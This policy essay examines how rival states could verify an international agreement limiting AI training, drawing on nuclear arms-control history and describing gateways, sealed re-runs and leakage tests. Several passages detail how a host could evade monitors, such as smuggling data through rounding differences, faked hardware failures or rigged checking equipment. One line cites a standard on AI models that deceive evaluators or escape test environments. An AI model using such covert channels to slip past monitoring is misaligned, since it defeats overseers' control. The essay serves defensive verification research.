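A device on the cables between chips could record a random sample of the data they exchange. The verifier would compare the sample with the traffic that the declared work should produce. The sample could include parts of the model, so the analysis would also have to take place in a sealed facility. Encryption would make the recordings useless unless the host shared its keys. Showing from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work is harder, and Baker and colleagues list this problem as unsolved.

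Physical sensors could record a cluster's power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. These measurements may show whether the cluster is training a model or serving users, but they are too coarse to enforce a rule that forbids only certain kinds of training. They are mainly useful for checking the total amount of computation against the host's records.

| Method | What it can prove | What the verifier learns | Computing cost | State in 2025–2026 |
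|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random re-runs | A sample of the declared work is genuine | Pass or fail | 0.3% to 3% of the original work in the example above | Feasible in principle, but needs a sealed facility and better tests for forgeries |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Every step was correct, or the model has a stated property | The statement, and hashes of the model and data | Extra work for every operation proved | Research systems for inference, fine-tuning and some audits |
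| Signed chip reports | A particular program ran on a secure chip | Hashes of the program, data and results | Small | On sale for protecting customers' data, but probably not secure enough against a state |
| Network monitoring | The traffic fits the declared work | Pass or fail if a sealed facility does the analysis, otherwise possibly parts of the model | Recording, analysis and some re-runs | No complete method of analysis |
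| Physical sensors | The total work roughly fits the records | When and how hard the chips worked, unless a sealed facility does the analysis | Small, plus some re-runs for comparison | Sensors exist, but the estimates are imprecise |

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose combining these methods with human sources in six layers: security features in the chips, network monitoring, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They intend each layer to cover the whole problem, checking that the declared work is genuine and permitted, that declared chips did nothing else, and that no large hidden clusters exist. To do this, the network and sensor layers also include re-runs, tests on separate computers and tracking chips from the factory onwards.

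Combining the layers helps because they fail for different reasons. A state that broke its chips' security could forge every signed report, but separate sensors might still detect the extra computation. The sensors would miss a violation smaller than their margin of error, but an intact chip could record it exactly.

Defeating a technical layer also takes people who might talk, because someone has to find a flaw in the chip, tamper with the hardware or slip an altered design into the factory. Even hiding a data centre from satellites by building it underwater could mean hiring one of the few companies that know how. Building a leading model also takes many people. The published papers credit 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could privately read some of their employer's declarations and meet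 the verifiers regularly. An engineer who had worked on an undeclared run might then notice that it was missing. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work.

Six layers are more likely to all miss a violation if one weakness can defeat several of them. Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If their failures are independent, all six will miss it only 1.6% of the time. But a state that limited its secret project to a few closely watched loyalists might evade whistleblowers, interviewers and foreign spies. If those three layers always succeeded or failed together, the chance that all six miss the violation would rise to about 6%. The network and sensor layers could also share a weakness, since both may send their data to the same sealed facility.

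The layers would also become available at different times. Baker and colleagues expect the human layers to provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but think states will probably be able to evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on secure processor for existing AI chips in less than two years, but expected the vast majority of methods to need years of research. Until those methods are ready, Scher and colleagues see switching the chips off as the only likely alternative to continuous on-site monitoring.

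### What can still leak

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals the statement it proves. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that a sufficiently detailed statement could let the verifier reconstruct the secret system. A laboratory that proved the exact size of its run, the amount of data and the final test score would reveal a good deal about its methods to rivals, much more than if it proved only that the run stayed below 10^25 operations.

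Repeated questions can undo this protection. Suppose the verifier learns that a run used fewer than 10^25 operations. If it could then ask whether the run used fewer than half that many, and keep halving the remaining range, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000. The parties would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier could ask them.

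These protocols also don't hide the timing of jobs or the power they use. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* warns that these details can still reveal a research strategy. Each extra layer of monitoring may create another such leak.

Negotiators would therefore need to measure leakage as well as detection. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. He considers the method useful, but he doesn't take it as evidence that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. He wants a technical body to test what each instrument reveals when a rival queries it repeatedly and combines the results with other data. The body would also give the host auditable evidence of what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Tests that find no leak don't prove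 there isn't one, because a rival may have a better attack than the testers.

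## Whether both sides can trust the checking equipment

Re-running random pieces of a laboratory's work in a sealed facility proves nothing if somebody has rigged the computers inside. The inspectors need assurance that a device reports accurately, which arms-control engineers call authentication. The host needs assurance that the device reveals only the agreed answer, which the engineers call certification.

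It is fairly easy to assure the host that a measuring device won't leak its secrets, or to assure the inspectors that the readings are genuine, but harder to do both, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012). If the host builds the device, it knows what is inside, but the inspectors have to trust equipment supplied by the state they suspect, which might show a pass whenever a technician pressed a hidden switch. If the inspectors build it, they can trust its readings, but the host may suspect that it contains a hidden transmitter, or a memory chip that they will take home. Letting each side examine the other's device doesn't solve the problem, because both will want to be the last to examine it in private. Whoever goes last could alter the device, so the other side would want to look again.

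Secure AI chips have the same weakness. They can quickly sign reports on their own work, but anyone who relies on the reports has to trust the chip's maker, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes. Chinese officials might doubt an Nvidia chip's report on an American laboratory and suspect an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre of passing secrets to Washington. American officials would have the same two worries about Huawei chips.

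### Red and green lights for warheads

Nuclear scientists faced this problem decades ago. A state that agreed to dismantle warheads would have to show that the objects it took apart were real warheads, without revealing how they worked. Past treaties avoided the problem by limiting missiles and bombers, and New START inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that an object was not a warhead.

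The scientists' main answer was the information barrier, equipment and procedures that take a secret measurement and reveal only an agreed answer, often a green or red light. Plutonium, for instance, gives off gamma rays that reveal its mix of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. The exact mix in a warhead may be secret, so the device might check only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. But the barrier also hides nearly everything that would tell inspectors whether the device was working, so from outside they couldn't distinguish a genuine green light from one wired straight to a battery.

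The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, so that the agency could check material from weapons while its shape or composition was still secret. They developed an information barrier, but the programme ended before the agency could use one in routine inspections.

Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007, the first in this field between a state with nuclear weapons and one without, according to their report *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). They agreed on a design for a device that connects a gamma-ray detector to a control unit, and each country built a prototype. An early exercise used a cobalt-60 source in place of plutonium (Hoibraten 2011). The team tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then improved its analysis and tested it again in 2014.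 They also wrote the software in both a high-level language and low-level assembly code to see which would be easier to authenticate. Both governments describe the device as a research tool, and no treaty has adopted it.

Inspectors also need to understand the place where they use a device. In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a British weapons establishment in an exercise about two fictional countries. For security reasons, the hosts wouldn't supply building plans or explain how the warhead containers were built. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge how well their seals would work or whether the hosts could fool the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. A data-centre inspection could fail in the same way, because even a perfect traffic recorder is of little use if the host won't let inspectors look for cables that bypass it. An American and British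 exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed that participants could easily lose confidence in the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

### Comparing warheads without recording their design

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston sought to rely less on information barriers, which they considered complicated and hard to authenticate and certify. In their method, a beam of neutrons passes through a warhead and forms bubbles in detectors behind it. The pattern of bubbles would normally reveal the warhead's design, but the host has secretly exposed the detectors beforehand, so they already hold the opposite pattern.

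Suppose 1,200 bubbles would form in each detector if nothing stood in the beam. If a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to form 400 bubbles in one detector, the host preloads that detector with 800. If 700 would form in another, the host preloads 500. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,200. The inspectors could have predicted this uniform count, so they learn nothing from it. A fake that formed 550 bubbles in the first detector would bring it to 1,350. Random variation is only about 35 bubbles (the square root of 1,200), so the 150-bubble difference would stand out.

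A cheating host could preload a set of detectors to match a fake. To guard against this, the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the suspect warhead and which on a reference warhead they already trust. If the host has prepared one set for each, the fake has a 50% chance of passing one round and about a 3% chance of passing five rounds.

The researchers' Nature paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), tested the idea by calculation. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built a version with seven detectors, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), and tested it on cubes of steel and aluminium instead of a warhead. An arrangement that matched the reference gave a flat count. The detectors clearly showed when the team swapped the cubes from left to right, or added or removed a steel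 one. The result was less clear when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, because chance alone would produce such an uneven count about 1.3% of the time. The experiment used no nuclear material, and it tested only one beam energy and one viewing angle.

In a review for Sandia National Laboratories, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that the method proves only that objects match, so they could all be identical empty containers. To guard against this, inspectors could take the reference warhead from a deployed missile, but they would have to keep track of it between inspections. Mistakes could also expose the warhead's design. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would still show the host's preloaded pattern, which inspectors could use to work out the design. Philippe and colleagues note that a cheating host risks exposing its secrets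 in this way, which might deter it. But an honest host could also expose secrets by misaligning its equipment.

Sandia later developed a device called CONFIDANTE that needs no secret preload and lets inspectors take the measurement themselves, according to R&D World. No treaty has adopted any of these methods. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* reported that decades of research had still not produced a complete protocol that both confirmed a warhead was genuine and protected its secrets.

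### Recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in June 2026, describes a design for a gateway that would record all the data entering and leaving an AI cluster without using any processor that both sides had to trust. A host could still run a forbidden job, but it would struggle to get the results out of the building without leaving a record.

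Every cable to the outside world would pass through the gateway. Data travels in packets, whose headers contain details such as port numbers. The sender can choose some of these details freely, so a host could use them to smuggle out information. The gateway's first stage, called an active warden, overwrites those details with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, as they would when choosing which work to re-run. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the host can't hide messages in the gaps between them.

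In the second stage, the verifier's computer hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the hashes out on a dedicated optical fibre. A passive optical splitter, which contains no electronics, divides the light and gives the host a copy. The host can compute the hashes itself and compare them with the copy to check that nothing else is leaving on that fibre. The verifier's computer might still hide a message in the timing of its signals, so a device controlled by the host sends them on at regular intervals. The verifier uses another splitter to check that this device hasn't changed the hashes.

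Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the host has to send the matching data to a sealed facility to be recomputed. In the main version of the design, the verifier's hashing computer can read everything that leaves the building, including answers to customers' questions. The host would therefore also have to make sure nobody removed the computer or its memory.

Nobody has built the gateway. The team's only experiment was a software simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second. By the team's deliberately high estimate, a cluster of 100,000 chips serving users could send out 320 billion bits a second, more than 8,000 times the simulation's rate. The gap is less serious than it looks, because other researchers have built wardens that handle 100 billion bits a second, and several gateways could share the traffic. Storage also looks affordable, since hard drives to hold a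 year of the cluster's output would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

A host could still smuggle data past the gateway, because a re-run has to tolerate small rounding differences, which the host could use to encode a message. These differences could hide an estimated 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the host could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the host controls every answer. The host would have less room to hide messages if re-runs matched exactly, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes outputs repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

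Faking hardware failures partway through answers would send only about 1,000 bits a day, but that could still transmit the 4,000-bit description of a training method in four days. Inspectors would therefore still need to check how the chips had spent their time. The gateway also can't stop messages that leave by radio, power line or heat, and the design doesn't limit secret messages coming in. Recorders inside the cluster might catch the hidden work, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes attaching them to individual chips as very difficult. Attaching them to the links between servers would be easier.

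### Ways to make equipment acceptable

The gateway lets each side keep its own computers. MacArthur and colleagues instead propose a single device that both sides design together. The host examines several finished copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the inspection and take at least one other home, where they can test it however they like, even by destroying it. No copy that has measured anything secret needs to leave the host's site.

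Suppose the host has made ten copies of the checking equipment and rigged some of them. The cheating succeeds only if the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home sound ones. If the inspectors take one home, the host's best plan is to rig five, which works 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9). If they take three home, the host's best chance falls to about 13%.

These figures hold only if an examination always reveals the rigging, which may not be true of modern chips. A saboteur can alter the chemical treatment of a chip's transistors, or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the package. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single check on design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

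If the two sides made a chip together, each could watch for changes to it, but they would have to follow it from the design software to the final packaging. They could also divide the work. For warhead detectors, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* suggests that the host supply the hardware that handles secret measurements and the inspectors supply its programming.

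Simple components leave fewer places to hide anything. MacArthur and colleagues recommend devices with as few functions as possible, parts that both sides can inspect fully, and even cabinets with windows. Some nuclear researchers favour "vintage" chips, made too long ago for anyone to have rigged them for a future treaty. Such chips may be fast enough for a radiation detector, but not for a data centre's traffic. The gateway would instead use modern chips whose circuits the user sets after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory wouldn't know which circuits to attack.

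| Approach | Why each side might trust it | Main weakness | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters | Each side uses its own computers and sees what the other's send | The host may have other ways to send data out | Design and simulation, with many parts already on sale |
| Joint manufacture | Both sides watch design and production | Costly, and a well-hidden change might escape both | Some joint design of warhead detectors |
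| Random selection | Inspectors can destroy copies they won't use | Examination may miss changes inside a modern chip | Proposed for warhead detectors, with practical details little studied |
| Simple or old components | Fewer places to hide anything, or no chance to rig them for the treaty | Old chips are too slow for data-centre traffic | Simple components used in the British and Norwegian prototypes |

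An AI treaty could combine these approaches. Inspectors might take apart randomly chosen splitters, which should contain only passive optical parts, and rely on the splitters to monitor the more complicated processors.

### What leaks when the equipment works

Equipment that works as designed can still reveal more to a rival than the parties intended. If the gateway sent one hash for every 100 packets, the number of hashes would show how busy the data centre was at each moment. The host could hide this by sending a constant number of hashes per second, some of them for dummy packets.

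Repeated measurements can turn a harmless error into a leak. In the warhead example, a slight misalignment might add three bubbles to one detector, too few to notice against a random variation of 35. Averaging 1,000 measurements would reduce the variation to about 1.1, and the extra three would then suggest the edge of a hidden part. Marleau and colleagues suggest mixing the detectors' counts together so that inspectors can't tell where each came from. An AI check could leak similarly. If honest re-runs failed slightly more often on one type of chip, years of passes and failures might reveal when the host had changed its hardware.

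Records reveal more when a rival can combine them with outside intelligence. If a spy obtained the exact contents of one group of packets, the rival could hash them and search its records for a match. A match would show when the packets left the data centre and which site they came from, and would confirm that the spy's information was genuine.

Stored hashes may also become easier to decode, because a rival can keep guessing texts until one has the right hash. *Fingerprinting* assumes that a specialised machine could make about 5 × 10^20 guesses in a month. If any of 200,000 tokens could appear at each position, the machine could try every three-token sequence and about a third of the four-token sequences in that time. If only 1,000 tokens were plausible at each position, it could try about half of the seven-token sequences. The paper therefore suggests putting at least ten tokens in each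 message or hashing many packets together.

If a better language model narrowed the choices further, to ten plausible tokens at each point, the same number of guesses would cover sequences of 20 tokens. Years from now, a rival might be able to read some of the traffic from a host that follows the ten-token advice today. Hashing 100 packets together, or including unpredictable details such as exact timestamps, would give the host a much larger safety margin.

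### Testing for filterability

Certification applies to a device, but these leaks depend on how the whole inspection system uses it. Daley's proposed standard of filterability covers the whole system, which must show whether the host is complying without exposing the host's secrets, and must let the host confirm that none were exposed. A system with a certified device could still fail this standard if inspectors could query the device without limit or keep its records forever.

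Testers would first have to specify the threat, including what the rival already knows, how many questions it can ask and how long it can keep the answers. They could then run the checking system on pairs of permitted jobs that differ in one secret, such as whether the work is civilian or military. Analysts playing the rival would receive the system's output and some outside information, then guess which job was which. Without a leak, they would be right about half the time. If they got 60 out of 100 pairs right, the chance of doing at least that well by luck would be about 3%. The testers could repeat the exercise with more questions, more outside information and newer AI models.

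Another team would have to try to cheat without the system noticing, because a device that always reports compliance would leak no secrets but would be useless as proof. Daley also asks for disclosed funding, independent replication and stated margins of error. For the most sensitive tests, a panel that both governments trust could publish its conclusions but keep secret any methods that would help a cheat. He accepts that some leakage is unavoidable, and that no treaty safeguard can limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

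### Joint research between rivals

Washington and Beijing could begin such tests before negotiating a treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Tests for AI would need much shorter cycles, and could perhaps start with unofficial exercises or parallel ones in each country. Government agencies, laboratories and chip makers would measure what each system could detect, what information it leaked and how quickly it gave warning.

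Shih and colleagues, a team of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how to make verification research trustworthy to both countries. They think practical arrangements will require further testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

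Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests more limited exchanges on emerging threats and on ways to detect and reduce dangerous AI abilities. The US and Chinese governments could hold these exchanges through their official dialogue and discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings. It also notes that research on the safety of advanced AI is more established in the United States than in China. American officials might therefore expect to teach more than they learn.

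One objection to joint research is that it can transfer the knowledge a state wants to protect. Engineers who learn how to find a rigged chip also learn something about how to rig one, and details of how a cluster moves data could help a rival build a better cluster. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which subjects rivals could safely work on together.

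Members of the British and Norwegian project limited the transfer by discussing no information that could help anyone build a nuclear weapon and by practising with stand-in materials and fictional countries. An AI project could similarly use a public model and ordinary commercial chips. A small trial of the traffic gateway would need only one AI server, the gateway and a computer to check the results. DeepSeek's software for repeatable outputs is already public, so the partners could use it without either government revealing anything new.

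Knowledge of how to defeat the equipment would be harder to share safely. A government that found a flaw in a jointly designed device might keep quiet and exploit it after the treaty took effect. If it reported every flaw, it would teach its rival new ways to attack other systems. Each government could test the device privately and reject it without giving a reason, but the other side would learn from the rejection that there was a flaw to look for.

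## How far the two fears explain states' refusals

Governments might refuse to sign a treaty even if engineers built verification equipment that both sides trusted. An official who rejects a treaty as unverifiable may mean it, or may be giving a publicly respectable reason to hide a less respectable one, such as a wish to stay ahead. These motives are hard to tell apart for AI because no two governments have yet bargained over AI inspections. The nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 are easier to judge because the governments argued about inspections for years and many of their papers are now public.

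### Three inspections or seven

The two sides initially disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. American officials considered a promise to disarm empty without adequate control, while Soviet officials thought foreign checks on military activity before any disarmament amounted to espionage. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds little reason to doubt that both were sincere.

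The Eisenhower administration insisted that any quota of inspections be based on what instruments could detect, and rejected a Soviet proposal to set the number politically. The Kennedy administration lowered the American demand to ten a year and then to seven, while the Soviet Union refused to go above three, as The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963. Its officials could not agree among themselves on how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

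An example with invented numbers illustrates how much four more inspections might have helped. Suppose that instruments picked up 70 tremors a year that might have been explosions, and that five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose tremors at random and always recognised a test when they visited the right place, three inspections would have a 20% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 42% chance. If better instruments could rule out all but 20 of the tremors, those chances would rise to 60% and 92%. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors, which would improve all four results. In this example, the better instruments help more than the four extra visits, but no such calculation can show whether a 60% chance is enough.

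The Harvard Crimson thought advances in seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted, but the US government maintained that the Soviet Union could still conceal underground tests below five kilotons, about a third the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Diplomats met ten times that winter before the Soviet side ended the talks on 31 January, according to the State Department's *258. Editorial Note*. The American armed forces also had doubts about their own government's position. The State Department's *February 1963* lists an item-by-item commentary on the arms-control agency's position paper, which General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent to the defence secretary that month. Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) describes pressure on both Eisenhower and Kennedy to end a moratorium on testing. Some Americans evidently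 wanted to keep testing, whatever inspectors might be able to see.

On 15 July Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman and his British colleague Lord Hailsham that he would now allow no inspections. The State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records their reply that they still preferred a complete ban but would accept, as a first step, a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, without inspections.

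This outcome fits the two fears well, because the governments banned the tests they could detect from outside and left out those they couldn't. It fits equally well with the explanation that some people never wanted to stop developing weapons, since the treaty let both countries continue through underground tests.

Later events help a little to separate the two. Seismology kept improving, and in 1996 governments opened a complete test ban for signature, with a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Much better detection was therefore not enough to secure agreement, though some senators who voted against the treaty still cited poor verification.

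### How good is good enough

A state can cheat on a nuclear test ban by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Engineers call this decoupling. Daley stresses that the effect was real but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. If a cavity muffled an explosion tenfold, a state that could otherwise hide a five-kiloton test could hide a fifty-kiloton one, but the cavity might not hide the test at all if satellites spotted the digging.

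The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied these disputes in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) and in a later book that covers them up to the Clinton administration. Daley concludes from her history that monitoring capability does not determine what counts as adequate verification. Instruments have measurable detection limits and false-alarm rates, which narrow the range of reasonable opinion, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Opponents of a test ban assumed that decoupling would be easy and treated any chance of it as disqualifying. Supporters emphasised how hard it would be and what a cheat would suffer if caught. Both sides used technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

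Daley expects the same contest over a limit on AI training. The parties would have to decide how large a secret run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly they must detect it, and how to count a run split among several sites. Some objections will expose real flaws, while others will be what he calls "killer amendments", demands designed to wreck the agreement. Negotiators could tell these apart by asking each critic, before the tests begin, what result would be good enough. A critic who names a detection rate and then accepts it had a real doubt, but one who raises the rate each time engineers reach it probably has another reason for objecting.

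The United States has had a working standard for verifying arms-control treaties since the 1980s. Paul Nitze, who negotiated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, defined effective verification as being able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that monitors should be able to detect patterns of small violations that pose no immediate danger. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* describes the Nitze-Baker standard as the closest thing to an official American test. The standard doesn't require certainty, and how much error it allows depends largely on context, as New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* explains.

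Officials who apply the standard to AI can reach different conclusions, depending on what they believe about the technology. MIRI guessed that monitors might miss at least 10,000 advanced chips. An official who thought a rival could turn a few months' lead into lasting dominance would consider that many hidden chips militarily significant. Another, who expected everyone to catch up within a year, might not. Better sensors would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how long a lead in AI would last.

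Governments have also relaxed their verification standards when it suited them. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected inspections for biological weapons, partly because it thought they would reveal little. Ten months later it signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited Russian and American nuclear warheads but, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, had no provisions for monitoring or verification. Inspections under the older START treaty still gave Washington some information until 2009, but it could hardly have considered verification essential in every case.

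Uppsala University (2026) compared treaties more systematically by scoring how intensively each one provides for verification. On average, treaties on high-risk subjects scored about 14 points higher than those on low-risk ones, so states tend to demand more checking where cheating would be more dangerous. But there were many outliers. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, while the Open Skies treaty, which permits observation flights, scored 36.47, above the high-risk average. Uppsala University attributes such cases mainly to politics. The scores also call for some caution, since the Antarctic Treaty received only 17.35 even though it lets its members' observers enter any station on the continent at any time.

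### What Washington and Beijing say

On Fox News in September 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the American case against an AI agreement. He argued that China had already rejected slowing the development of advanced AI and that, unlike in the Cold War, the United States could not check whether its rival was keeping a promise. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, alluding to Ronald Reagan's motto "trust but verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

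Sacks gave other reasons in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He said that if the United States paused, China would "race ahead", and that fears about AI were becoming a panic. Reliable verification might answer the first objection, because Washington would know whether China had paused too, but it would not answer the second, because an official who believes companies can manage the risks has little reason to want a treaty.

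Trump has said less about verification than about American leadership. On the day of his September summit with Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he argued that rules might destroy the technology's extraordinary opportunities, though he accepted that it had some "bad elements" to watch.

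China's position on slowing down is less clear than Sacks suggested. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called that month for slower AI development worldwide and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. When Reuters asked for a response on 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry replied that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, reads this as an objection to Amodei's framing, not a position on any particular way of slowing down. An account linked to Chinese state media said the United States must show that safety rules bind its own companies before substantive talks can begin.

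China's safety rules differ from the oversight Amodei proposed. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public. A national standards committee has also published guidance on models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside laboratories during training, and Zhao notes that neither country's rules provide for this. Each government would therefore have to accept foreign inspectors in its laboratories before it had decided what role its own inspectors should have.

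The two governments have nevertheless reached several understandings. In May they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which China's Foreign Ministry confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A channel like this needs no inspectors, because each government decides what to report.

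Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 19 November Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent announced it on television the next day, but it does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account includes keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike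 or only the whole operation. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Trump then told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reported no details of their content or timing. The plan need not contradict his Shenzhen speech, since he may object to global rules but not to a private deal with Xi.

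By early December, neither government had published verification terms for any of these understandings. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Under the latest American step, companies that signed the White House accord must hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Published audits might help show Beijing that American companies follow safety rules, but the accord is voluntary.

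### Four other explanations

If the two fears were the main obstacle, safer and more reliable checks should bring governments closer to an agreement. Four other explanations suggest that such checks would make less difference. Each would leave its own kind of evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it over the two fears |
|---|---|
| The leader expects a decisive advantage | It refuses limits that it could check with its own satellites, and becomes more willing as its lead shrinks |
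| No terms suit both sides | The parties settle how to inspect but fail to agree on who may keep what |
| Companies or ministries resist | They oppose checks that would expose none of their secrets, or oppose similar rules at home |
| Nobody would punish a violation | Governments learn of violations and do nothing effective |

Statements by American officials strongly support the first explanation. Bessent told the Wall Street Journal in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," as quoted in *MAD problem*, an article on AI and arms control. A leader that believed this would have little reason to accept even reliable monitoring, as Daley warned of his reference case.

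Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, combine this explanation with the fear of cheating. They argue that China would sign an agreement in order to break it, while American courts would make the United States comply. They also argue that inspectors couldn't check AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any visible change. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing the verification argument.) But their main objection is that the two countries' aims are incompatible, so even perfect inspections wouldn't change their recommendation that the United States go as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and talent.

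Their view of chips also weakens the claim that nothing about AI can be checked. They call for strict controls on AI hardware, including chips already sold, and on Chinese access through cloud services. Export controls don't require the rival's consent, so they are easier to start than treaty inspections. But enforcing them requires knowing where the chips are, which is also the first thing treaty inspectors would need to know.

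In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, an interview with Lindsay, Graylin rejects the common claim that China would not slow down if the United States did. Neither he nor Sacks can cite a test of this claim, because neither country has made a serious offer. Trump moved towards joint guardrails as Chinese developers were catching up, as the first explanation predicts. But he also faced technology outages and voters hostile to data centres, so the shrinking lead may have had little influence on his decision.

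The state leading an AI race might accept some limits, but not the ones its rival would accept. Suppose winning is worth 100, the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and racing lowers each side's payoff by 10. If they race, the leader can expect 70 and the follower 10. An agreement that imposed equal limits and gave each side 50 would suit the follower but not the leader, even if both could verify it perfectly. An agreement that gave the leader 80 and the follower 20 would leave both better off than racing, but it would lock the follower into second place.

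Chinese officials may be particularly unwilling to accept that. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *MAD problem*, says that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically stronger country, and that memories of the nineteenth-century "unequal treaties" make officials wary of deals that might fix China in a lower rank. The article also describes Chinese fears that sharing safety data is a trick to obtain secrets. Both the fear of leaks and the dispute over rank are therefore present, and only actual talks could show which would ease first.

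Amodei proposes that China cooperate in slowing AI down, but he also wants measures to preserve the American lead. Poe Zhao expects Beijing to judge such a plan by its effect on competition as well as on safety. Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, object that slowing everyone down would help China because it is behind.

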